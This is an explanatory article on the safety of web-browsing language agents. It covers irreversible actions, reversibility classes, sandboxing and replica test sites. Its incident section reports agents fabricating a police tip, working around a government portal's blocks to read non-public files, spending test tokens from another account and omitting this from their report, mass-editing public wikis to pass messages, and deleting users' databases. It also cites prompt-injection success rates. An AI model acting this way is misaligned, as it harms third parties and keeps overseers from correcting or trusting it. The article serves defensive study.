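# Safety of language agents that act on the internet: irreversible actions, sandboxing and simulated rehearsal

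## What a web agent does, and which actions cannot be undone

A web agent is a language model that pursues a goal by operating a browser or web services, one action at a time. The model itself only produces text, and software around it converts part of that text into clicks, keystrokes and requests to websites. People use these agents to shop, book appointments and fill in job applications, and many of these tasks end in an action that changes something outside the browser.

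Much of this work happens on live websites, where an agent's actions can affect real accounts, money and people. Most of what an agent does there is reading and navigating, which leaves nothing that anyone would want to reverse. But a few actions are irreversible, meaning that the agent and its user cannot undo the effects, or can do so only with great effort or expense, or with someone else's consent. Placing an order, sending a message or deleting a file can be irreversible. Whether a particular click can be undone often depends on facts that the page does not show.

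### The loop and its notation

Suppose a user in Lisbon asks an agent to buy the cheapest direct flight to London on 12 March, for no more than €200. The airline sells the same seat at two fares. The Light fare costs €140 and is non-refundable. The Flex fare costs €190 and is refundable, minus a €30 fee. The user's meeting in London may move to another day, but the user did not think to tell the agent.

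The agent first observes the current page, usually through a screenshot or a text listing of the page's buttons, links and fields. The model then proposes an action based on this observation and the user's instruction. The surrounding software executes the action in the browser, and the agent receives a new observation, whether or not the page has changed. This loop repeats until the model outputs a stop action or hits a limit on the number of steps. The range of actions is small. In *ClawBench*, a test of agents on everyday online tasks, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same browser tools for navigating to an address, clicking, typing, scrolling and observing the page.

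Researchers usually write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a system that forecasts the outcome of an action before the agent takes it. The paper writes the process with six symbols, (S, A, O, T, R, Ω).

- S is the set of states. One state is the complete condition of everything relevant at one moment: the page in the browser, the airline's seat inventory, the user's bank balance.
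- A is the set of actions, such as clicking an element or entering text.
- T is the transition function. Given a state s and an action a, it yields the next state, s′ = T(s, a).
- O is the set of observations, and Ω is the function that produces them. In state s the agent receives o = Ω(s), and never s itself.
- R is the reward, 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 if it has not.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. "Partially observable" matters most for safety. On the airline's payment page, for example, the refund conditions may be inside a folded panel. Suppose the page displays only the flight number and a "Pay now" button, whether the basket holds a Light ticket (state s₁) or a Flex ticket (state s₂). The two observations are then identical, Ω(s₁) = Ω(s₂), but pressing the button has different results,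 T(s₁, a) ≠ T(s₂, a). The agent cannot tell the two cases apart from what the page displays. It has to open the panel, remember the fare from an earlier page, or know the airline's terms from another source.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same notation and allows transitions to be random, because the content of live pages changes on its own. Between the agent's observation and its click, another customer may take the last seat or the price may rise.

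None of the six symbols indicates whether an action is dangerous. R measures whether the agent finished the task, and buying the Light ticket finishes it, because the ticket is direct, on the right day, under €200 and the cheapest on offer. To account for irreversible actions, a designer has to check separately, for each transition from s to s′, whether any path leads back from s′ to s.

### Browser state and server state

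Whether an action can be undone depends a good deal on which machine stores the change. The browser stores some state, such as how far the user has scrolled, which menu is open, and the text in an unsent form. Other state is stored on the website's server, which the user does not control. Placing an order, publishing a post or deleting a file changes the server's records, and the page in the browser only shows those records as they were when the server sent it.

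Dihan and colleagues make a similar but not identical distinction between temporary and persistent state. They count cookies and local storage (data a browser saves, such as a login) as persistent because they outlast the page, even though they sit on the user's own machine. By this definition, an agent that logs out changes persistent state even if it doesn't change any order or file.

A browser's back button returns to an earlier page but does not undo actions taken on the site. An early version of the HTTP standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *13.13 History Lists*, specifies that a browser's history should show what the user saw when the page first arrived and should not try to show the current state of the resource. This is a minor nuisance for a person, but it can mislead an agent, which judges its situation from what it observes. If an agent pays for a flight,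 presses Back and sees the payment form as it looked before the purchase, it may conclude that the payment failed and buy a second ticket.

A click can change the server only if the browser sends a request. According to *HTTP request methods*, a page on MDN, a reference site for web developers, a GET request should only retrieve data, whereas a POST request submits data and often changes the server's state. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* calls GET and a few other types of request "safe" because they aren't meant to change anything on the server, although the server may still log the visit. Software can use the request type as a rough sign that an action may have had lasting effects, but this relies on each site's developers following the convention.

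An agent also cannot tell from a button's appearance which type of request it will send. thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, an article from a software consultancy, notes that designers can make buttons look like links and links like buttons, and that scripts can send either type of request without a click. On test copies of websites, software from Dihan and colleagues flagged in advance the clicks and key presses that seemed likely to alter stored data, but a later check of the network traffic confirmed only about 37% of them. This result measures false alarms. It does not measure how often harmless-looking controls alter data, which matters more for an agent with a credit card.

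Many tasks have one moment at which the change becomes durable. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) calls it the commit point. Scrolling, opening menus, switching tabs and typing into a form all come before it, and the agent can reverse them by closing, clearing or going back. Paying or pressing "Save", "Submit" or "Send" commits the change. Zhang and colleagues relied on the same idea when they tested agents on 144 live sites. For each of 153 tasks, a person first completed the workflow and identified the single request that would commit the irreversible step. The test software then blocked that request and let everything before it through. They selected tasks for which this works, leaving out any workflow with a chain of irreversible changes along the way, so their results do not show how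 often an ordinary errand has exactly one commit point.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Research on automated planning, a field older than language models, first treated reversibility as a yes-or-no question. An action was reversible if some sequence of further actions could restore the previous state. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a safety check for agents that call software tools, describes how later work treated reversibility as a matter of degree. Dhulipala and colleagues set a stricter test for the web. The sequence must stay within a fixed length, restore a state that looks the same as before, and leave no lasting side effects. The agent must also be able to complete it without outside intervention, special privileges or a remedy that might not work.

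An action that fails this test may still be far from catastrophic, and actions fall into four degrees of reversibility. Some are free to undo, such as ticking a box in a form that the agent has not yet sent. Others cost money to undo, such as buying the Flex ticket, which the user can cancel at any time for €30. A third group can be undone only with another party's consent. For example, the airline might make an exception for the Light ticket after a phone call, but it doesn't have to. The rest are impossible to undo. No one can give back a seat once the plane has left, so a purchase can become harder to undo even if the user does nothing.

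Published schemes classify actions in similar ways. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts them into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. For exact restoration, it requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent or its user already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) has four classes, and one of its examples of a compensable action is booking a ticket that the user can cancel for a fee.

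The schemes classify messages differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats an erroneous notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message, because deletion does not remove what a reader already knows. The right classification depends on the error, since a second email can correct a wrong arrival time but cannot undo the disclosure of a passport scan to a stranger. A rule that has to cover both cases before anyone knows which one has occurred does better to follow Waghmare and Sufi.

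Even people who share a classification scheme find it hard to apply. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 with the help of an AI system. Only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. This review cannot establish how reliable the classes are, because Sufi was the only reviewer, was also a co-author, and mostly approved suggestions in batches. The disagreements are still informative because they concerned whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it, and neither can be determined from a tool's name.

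The same button can do something reversible on one site and irreversible on another. "Delete" may move a file to a bin that the user can empty or restore for a month, or it may destroy the only copy. Even within one site, an administrator may be able to restore what an ordinary account holder cannot. Waghmare and Sufi tested an action that seems to affect only the browser, closing a tab with a half-written draft in it. When they reopened the tab, text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Where the page used a rich-text editor (the kind with bold type and bullet points) and had saved nothing, all three browsers lost the draft. Where the page had saved every keystroke to local storage, all three recovered it. The tests used a handful of short drafts on pages made for the purpose, so they don't show how often people lose work this way, but they do show that reopening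 a tab does not always restore its state.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. In another of their tests, an agent edited a file, a second writer then changed it, and the experimenters restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In every such case, this erased both the agent's mistake and the second writer's work. Cancelling a flight is a milder example, because the fare may have risen by the time the user books again.

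### The flight, step by step

We can use these distinctions to label each step of the agent's errand. The last step assumes that the user also asked the agent to send the itinerary to a colleague.

| Step | What changes, and where | Can the agent or its user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type the cities and the date | Text in the browser | Yes, free: clear the fields |
| Press "Search" | At most a log entry on the server | Nothing to undo |
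| Open the €140 fare, scroll past the folded conditions | The view in the browser | Yes, free: go back |
| Select the fare | The server may hold a seat for some minutes | Yes, free: empty the basket or let the hold lapse |
| Type the passenger's name and passport number | Text in the browser, unless a script sends it early | Yes, free, until a request carries it off |
| Press "Continue" | The airline's server stores the passenger's details | Not fully: the airline may delete them on request, but it has received them |
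| Press "Pay now" | An order at the airline, a charge at the bank | Flex: yes, for €30. Light: only if the airline consents |
| Email the itinerary to the colleague | A message in someone else's inbox | No |

On the strict reading, the email is the least reversible step in the table, but it is close to harmless, while the Light ticket, which the airline could in principle take back, may cost the user €140. Waghmare and Sufi stress that reversibility and severity are separate questions. An agent that paused before every irreversible action would pause before many that nobody minds. WebGuard, a classifier for web actions, sorts them by level of risk rather than reversibility.

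Zhai and colleagues use the reversibility ratio ρ to measure how exposed a task is. ρ is the share of available tools that either have no effects or have effects that can be exactly undone. If an agent has ten tools and only the payment tool falls outside that group, ρ = 0.9. They claim that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)·n actions with unavoidable costs. For a flight booking that takes thirty actions, this gives at least three, but the booking needs only one payment. The formula would hold if agents used all their tools equally often, but they scroll and click many times for each payment. The ratio also doesn't account for the size of the payment.

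Their main argument does not depend on the formula. Suppose the user writes, a minute after the purchase, that the meeting has moved to 13 March. If the agent has only searched and filled in forms, it can start again with almost nothing lost. If it has bought the Flex ticket, someone must pay €30, and if it has bought the Light ticket, the new request may require paying for a second flight. A better model or plan does not help at that stage, because the agent has already bought the ticket. Any safeguard must therefore act before the commit point or change what the commit point does.

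### Four answers

Developers and researchers have proposed four ways to do this. The first is to isolate the agent, either in a sandbox, which should keep its actions from affecting anything outside, or in a replica, a self-hosted copy of a website that the operator can reset. The second is rehearsal, in which a world model (a model that predicts what state follows from a given state and action) forecasts the outcome of a proposed action before the agent decides whether to take it. The third is confirmation, in which a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. The fourth is to make actions reversible, for instance by giving the agent tools that save the earlier state, delay placing an order, or include a way to cancel. A designer can combine these methods. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes agent designs that draw on sandboxes, simulation before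 action, human approval and compensating actions.

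## What has gone wrong when agents acted on live websites

The best-documented accidents happened in the summer of 2026, mostly while AI companies were training or testing their own models rather than serving customers. The agents had ordinary tasks, such as looking up statistics, trying out web pages or updating a piece of software, and nobody had asked them to break into anything or deceive anyone. Most of the details come from the companies' own incident reports, which the press has quoted at length, and from the affected organisations, which sometimes judged the same events more serious than the companies did.

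### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. On 18 July 2026, one of those pages was on a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings, and the model submitted a tip about one of the cases. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the text, which claims that the writer saw "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asks the police to get in touch. The model had made this up. It left the name and contact fields empty, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, which summarises Ars Technica's reporting.

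According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by The Pulse of NH, the company had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms. The list covers the actions that most obviously cost money or expose someone's identity, and an anonymous tip involves none of them. The instructions left the model to decide whether a false tip was "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi would class the tip as irreversible, like any other message to an outsider.

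The tip did little damage because it landed in spam and never reached homicide investigators, not because of Anthropic's precautions. Police staff normally review tips before passing them on, as UA.News notes, so a person might have caught it anyway. The police can now disregard the tip, but if a detective had spent a week on it or called the victim's family, no correction could have undone that. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable, while Anthropic in its report described the impact of this and its other incidents as minimal.

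Neither the police nor the victim's family had agreed to take part in a test. A person who lets an agent shop for them accepts some risk in return for convenience, but a detective who reads tips gets no benefit from the agent. Third parties also do much of the work of undoing an error, because the mistake is in their inbox or on their server and only they can remove it.

The same Anthropic report covers a case in which the model misjudged which step would submit a form. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says that the model submitted forms to a government website, which Anthropic did not name, when it should have stopped just before submission. This is probably the incident that UA.News describes, citing a New York Times report based on anonymous sources, in which the model sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US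 State Department form. None of the applications went any further. In several cases the model pressed the last button because it expected another confirmation page. UA.News gives the same explanation for the Philadelphia tip, but that fits badly with Anthropic's statement that its instructions there did not rule out submitting forms.

An instruction to stop before the final step works only if the agent can tell which step is final. Some sites show a review page after the form and others don't, and the button can have the same label on both kinds of site.

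### A research task that ended in a government portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that researchers use to look up aggregate statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restriction and retrieved non-public material along with the public figures. This happened on 18 June in America and Europe, which was early on 19 June in eastern Australia.

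OpenAI later described the extent of the access in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had opened patient records, obtained credentials, deleted data or set up a way to regain access.

Staff can delete the test file, but nobody can undo the agent's reading of aggregate statistics and file names, though these are among the less harmful things it could have read. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The response was considerably larger than the damage. The government set up a taskforce and opened a forensic investigation with the help of its signals intelligence agency, and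 the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a newer platform. A site's owner cannot know at first whether an intrusion is harmless, so they have to investigate it as potentially harmful.

Anthropic calls this pattern "persistence": a model that cannot complete its task as given works around a restriction when it should stop. The company applied the term to most of the behaviour in its own October report, according to the Los Angeles Times. The term fits the Medicare case better than the Philadelphia one, where nothing had blocked the model. A plausible but not established explanation is that the usual reward R counts only finished tasks, so an agent that stops at a refusal scores the same as one that never tried. Training on such a reward gives the agent some reason to look for another route and no reason to stop.

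The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw similar behaviour in its own trials. It had set up some tasks wrongly, so agents could hardly complete them as intended. Some agents then looked for other ways to proceed, including actions outside the scope of the test, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*.

A substitute action can also fail at its purpose and still have a lasting effect. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. The citation failed, so the upload did not improve the answer, and nobody could be sure of taking the published data back.

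Some specialists put more of the blame on people. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what looks like autonomy is agents filling in blanks that people left. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) mentions critics who attribute many of the incidents to security lapses at the companies. Both explanations fit the Philadelphia case, where a longer list of forbidden actions would probably have prevented the tip. They fit the Medicare case less well, because although OpenAI could have given the agent narrower web access, a gap in the instructions does not explain why it continued after the portal had refused it.

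### Test cryptocurrency from someone else's account

On 26 June another OpenAI model, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol in internal training, ran into a fee it had no means of paying. It had to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and deploy contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, to a test network called Sepolia. Developers use Sepolia to try out Ethereum software before they release it. Its tokens have no monetary value, but deploying a contract still costs a fee in those tokens. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company had given the model no funded account and no permission to spend from one it found by itself.

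The model first tried to get free test tokens from the public services that hand them out, but could not get any, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. It then looked for accounts that anyone with certain public information could access, checked 362 of them and found one with enough in it. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reproduces parts of the model's written reasoning. The model questioned whether using the funds was ethical, answered that they were "effectively abandoned" and the tokens "valueless", and paid the fee.

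The model may well have been right about the harm, since the holder lost tokens that nobody can sell and someone could compensate the holder by sending the same number back. But OpenAI objected that the model had substituted its own estimate of harm for the account holder's permission and then acted on it. Harm and permission are separate checks, and an agent is badly placed to merge them because it estimates harm from what it can observe. An abandoned account looks the same from outside as one whose owner needs the balance for a test the next morning. Only the owner knows which it is, and the agent could not find out by estimating the tokens' value more accurately.

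The model's final report left out that it had chosen and spent from someone else's account. The quoted passages don't show whether the omission was deliberate, although Engadget writes that the agent hid the act. Either way, the omission would have misled anyone who relied on the report, and OpenAI did not find the payment until 25 September. Concealment is clearer in another of the cases that Hürriyet Daily News describes, where a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and keep this from the user.

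### Edits to public wikis

In May and June 2026, agents that had only been asked to look things up wrote thousands of posts on other people's websites. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were working on timed research questions and that their web access was supposed to be controlled. They discovered that they could edit public wikis, and used the pages to pass answers and links to one another.

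Most of the activity took place on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) summarises an investigation by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and two other researchers, who rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They found roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The agents first managed to write to the site on 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting the posts, and the agents put up backup pages. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day.

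Changes to a wiki are about as easy to undo as any on the web, because the software keeps earlier versions of each page and an editor can restore them. But the agents posted nearly 600 times a day on average, on a site that had been getting about two edits a year, and a moderator who had no part in OpenAI's research had to remove the posts. A check that assesses each action separately would rate every post as easy to undo and miss the total work of removing them.

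The full extent is uncertain. The researchers counted about 1,000 further posts on other sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a group of volunteers has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high-school chemistry class's wiki. Most of those finds are only a handful of posts, and much of the attribution has not been independently confirmed.

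The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, published its own findings on 5 October. It believes that agents operated by OpenAI made unapproved edits to its wikis, though not on pages that general readers see, and that almost all of these edits were tests. Wikipedia allows automated editing if the operator discloses it and the community's editors approve it (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*), but these agents had no such approval. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) also reports that agents tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts, and that their heavy traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one service in May, which, unlike the edits, cannot be reversed. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

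OpenAI did not tell the public about the German wiki incident until September. Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had written about it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI explained that it had treated misaligned behaviour (actions its models take that nobody intended) mainly as a research question to be covered in research publications. In an update on 25 September, it acknowledged that agents had left messages on public wiki pages that later needed cleaning up, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

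### Deleted files and databases

In the cases so far, agents acted on strangers' sites, but an agent can also do damage with access its user deliberately gave it. On 12 July 2026 the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, recorded reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and entire operational databases without their consent. OpenAI had presented Sol as its new flagship three days earlier, in *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The monitor's entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), attributes the losses to the model misreading its users' instructions and permissions. Software wrote the entry's text from press coverage, so it is weaker evidence than the parliamentary documents or a wiki's edit history, but it concerns people using a finished product for their own work.

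A database has little defence against this kind of error. The Medicare portal could refuse a request that a visitor had no right to make, but when an agent acts through its user's own account, its request to delete a table arrives with valid credentials, and the server cannot tell that the user never wanted it. Access to the account lets the agent do anything the account can do, including things the user has not approved.

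The user can recover the data only if someone arranged, before the agent started, for a copy that the same credentials cannot delete. Even then, restoring the copy loses any changes made since the backup. If a shop restores last night's database at noon, it loses the morning's orders. Waghmare and Sufi saw the same kind of loss when they restored an edited file. The longer the owner waits to restore, the more work they can lose.

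### How late discovery makes an error permanent

The four incidents with known dates took very different lengths of time to come to light.

| Incident | When the agent acted | When the company found out | When those affected found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September, after 72 days | 7 October, after 81 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August, by the 12th at the latest | 10 September, by an email that staff saw the next day |
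| Test cryptocurrency | 26 June | 25 September, after 91 days | Unknown |
| German wiki | 24 May to 22 June | Probably by 21 June | June, when a moderator saw the posts |

Many remedies are available only for a limited time, so the user can undo an action only if someone discovers the error before that time runs out. The companies took at least six weeks to find the first three errors in the table. If any of those agents had instead moved a stranger's file to a bin that keeps deleted files for a month, the file would have been permanently deleted before the company discovered the error, even though it could have been restored at first.

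An uncorrected error does more damage over time when other people act on it. The morning after the tip, a phone call to the Philadelphia police would have been enough to correct it. By October, if the tip had reached a detective, a correction would have come too late to prevent any interviews the tip had prompted.

Three of the errors took so long to find partly because they left no sign that an outsider would notice. The tip sat in a spam folder, and the payment was missing from the model's own report. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if his company had not written to the agency. The moderator of the German wiki, however, found the agents within weeks because thousands of new posts had appeared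 on a dormant site.

The companies had records of what their agents had done, but searching those records takes far longer than the actions took. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that the company is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and expects the work to take months. The search uses about 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon told the hearing the review goes back to November 2025.

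OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August but did not warn Services Australia until 29 days later, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard of it about a week after that. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information.

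Delays this long are avoidable in at least some cases. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and that an alarm goes off when a model uses the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, with this system in place, the company alerted the New South Wales government to a later incident within 48 hours. This is only one case, and it rests on the company's own account. An alarm also depends on records that the agent cannot write or edit, which is why Degioanni argues that oversight must rest on something other than the agent's reports about itself.

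### Why the cases give no rate of harm

These cases cannot show how often an agent's actions harm someone, because they include only incidents that somebody found and made public. OpenAI said that the six reports it published in September describe individual cases and do not indicate how frequently such behaviour occurs. The company has notified more than 100 organisations, but this is a count of organisations rather than incidents. It covers anything from a serious breach to a few stray posts, and it is growing as the review continues.

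The total number of actions is also missing, and the rates that can be calculated per test run differ widely. Agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Live Science, or about one run in 12. Anthropic found three break-ins at outside organisations in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, according to the Associated Press, or about one in 47,000. The first rate is almost 4,000 times the second. The institute counted any unsanctioned action, whereas Anthropic counted successful intrusions, and many of Anthropic's runs may have had no way to reach a real organisation. Neither rate applies to an agent that books a flight, because both come from tests of hacking ability. Both are also rates per run, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in a run.

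Agents may misbehave more or less often in ordinary use than in training and testing. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product, which suggests that customers' agents misbehave less often. But customers give agents their passwords, payment cards and databases, and a company reviewing its own training runs may not see what happens when agents use them.

The small harm in most of these cases is also a poor guide to their severity. The harm was small because a spam filter protected the police site, the portal held harmless aggregate figures, and the tokens were worthless. The agents did not choose the police site or the portal for those reasons. The model that spent the tokens did consider their value, but it still had no permission to spend them.

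## The case for keeping agents off the live web

In most of those incidents, chance limited the damage. Security engineers argue that, because nobody can guarantee an agent will always judge correctly, someone should decide beforehand which files, websites and accounts its mistakes can affect.

### Limiting the damage in advance

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do (the "blast radius"). Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the blast radius grows as developers give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives its agents enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

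Training a model to behave well, or screening its actions with a second model, does not always work. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. An automatic check in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, misses about 17% of actions that overstep what the user wanted.

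Small error rates add up over many actions. If an agent makes a harmful mistake with probability p at each action, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, the chance is about 3% for a 30-action flight booking and 63% for 1,000 actions. Real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why engineers do not want to rely on a low error rate alone.

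A boundary around the agent works whether the mistake comes from a careless user, the model itself, or an attacker who has manipulated it. A password that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send login credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs, but all used the same prompt, so this is not a general failure rate. The model's safeguards had nothing suspicious to detect because the request came from the agent's own user, but a block on outgoing connections would have stopped the transfer.

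Sandboxing also reduces the need for supervision. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents the sandbox in Claude Code as an alternative to asking the user about every action. The agent can read files and write within its workspace without interruption, but it has no network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. That figure measures convenience rather than accidents prevented, though a user who sees fewer requests may read each one more carefully.

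### Machine, network and credentials

The most basic layer of sandboxing is a separate machine, or software that imitates one. A container is a closed-off part of a computer that has its own files but usually shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, which generally makes it harder to escape than a container. Both protect the host computer because an agent that deletes a system file or installs malware does so inside the sandbox.

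Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has selected. Those folders remain exposed because the agent has to work on them, so Cowork offers three levels of access: read only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The third would stop an agent from deleting a user's files, which GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly did, but an agent with write access may still be able to replace a file's contents.

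A virtual machine does not stop an agent from posting on a website, so the engineer has to restrict the network, usually by blocking every server not on an approved list. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic uses this restriction to stop a compromised agent from leaking information or downloading malware, and that the company considers file and network isolation effective only together. An agent with free network access could send out any private file it can read, and one that can rewrite system files might switch off the network restriction.

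An allowlist that restricts an agent to an airline's website prevents it from filing a police tip or editing a wiki. But the list doesn't limit what the agent can do on the airline's site. Anthropic has come to treat each approved address as permission to use every function available there, which on an airline's site includes both searching for flights and paying for them.

Credentials can restrict an agent more precisely, because the website's own server enforces them. If Sol's users had given it separate read-only accounts, the servers would have refused the reported deletions. For the flight to London, the user could give the agent a prepaid card with €200 on it and an email account used for nothing else. Cowork keeps the user's passwords outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a temporary token with fewer permissions, which the user's organisation can revoke without changing any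 password.

Isolation makes agents harder to oversee. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software could not inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. Logs alone did not help OpenAI and Anthropic find their agents' errors quickly.

### Copies of websites

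An agent with no network access cannot practise on the web, so researchers give it replica sites. The best-known are in *WebArena*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023). They looked through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, picked the four most common kinds of site, and built one of each from open-source software. They filled the sites with data from real ones and gave the agent an account with a history.

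| Site | Software | Data | The agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Adobe Magento | About 90,000 products with prices and reviews | A customer with more than 35 orders over two years |
| Discussion forum | Postmill, similar to Reddit | 127,390 posts in 95 forums | An active member with many posts and comments |
| Software development | GitLab | 300 projects | A maintainer of several popular projects |
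| Shop administration | Magento's administration pages | The software's sample data | A shop owner who can change everything |

The account histories let researchers set tasks such as finding out when the customer last bought shampoo. They also give the agent data it could damage. An agent logged in as a shop owner with full permissions can delete products and reviews, so researchers can test, without risking a real shop, whether it does.

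Zhou and colleagues package each site as a Docker image, a file that contains the site's code, its database and the other software it needs. Starting the image creates a running copy of the site in a container. To reset the site, the researcher deletes that container and starts a new one from the same image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. The reset undoes any order, post or deletion from the previous run. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) presents software that runs such tests and automates the reset, so that one agent's changes, such as a new user biography, do not affect the next agent's test.

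Controlling the server also makes results easier to check. WebArena's scoring software can search the shop's database for an order, whereas an outsider testing a live shop would have to rely on what the pages display. The software scores task success, but the same access would let a researcher look for changes that nobody requested.

*VisualWebArena* (2024) applies the method to tasks that require an agent to understand images. It has 910 tasks on a shop, a forum and a classified ads site, with text and pictures from real websites. In both collections, the same action in the same state always has the same result, unlike on live sites.

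Newer replicas are easier to set up and run in parallel. The websites in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, store their state in a text file that a researcher can edit, save and reset. Each agent gets its own version of that state, so several can use one site at once without affecting each other. *OSWorld 2.0* uses replicas to avoid shifting page layouts and bot defences, and to keep agents from polluting real companies' data. Its agents still have full access to the open web for search and browsing. Such access can be risky even for research tasks, since OpenAI's agents edited public wikis when they were only supposed to be looking things up. A replica protects the site it copies, but it only works as a sandbox if network restrictions keep the agent there.

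Building replicas by hand limits how many there can be. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe software that reconstructs a resettable site from a real web address without manual work on each one. They have produced 244 sites with 12,984 tasks. They compare this with replaying a recorded site, which works only for pages and interactions that someone captured, and with having a model generate a site, which may differ from the original. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 5,856 runs in the reconstructed sites raised its success rate on a revised version of WebArena by 13.33 percentage points, so practice on one set of replicas can carry over to another.

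### Tree search with resets

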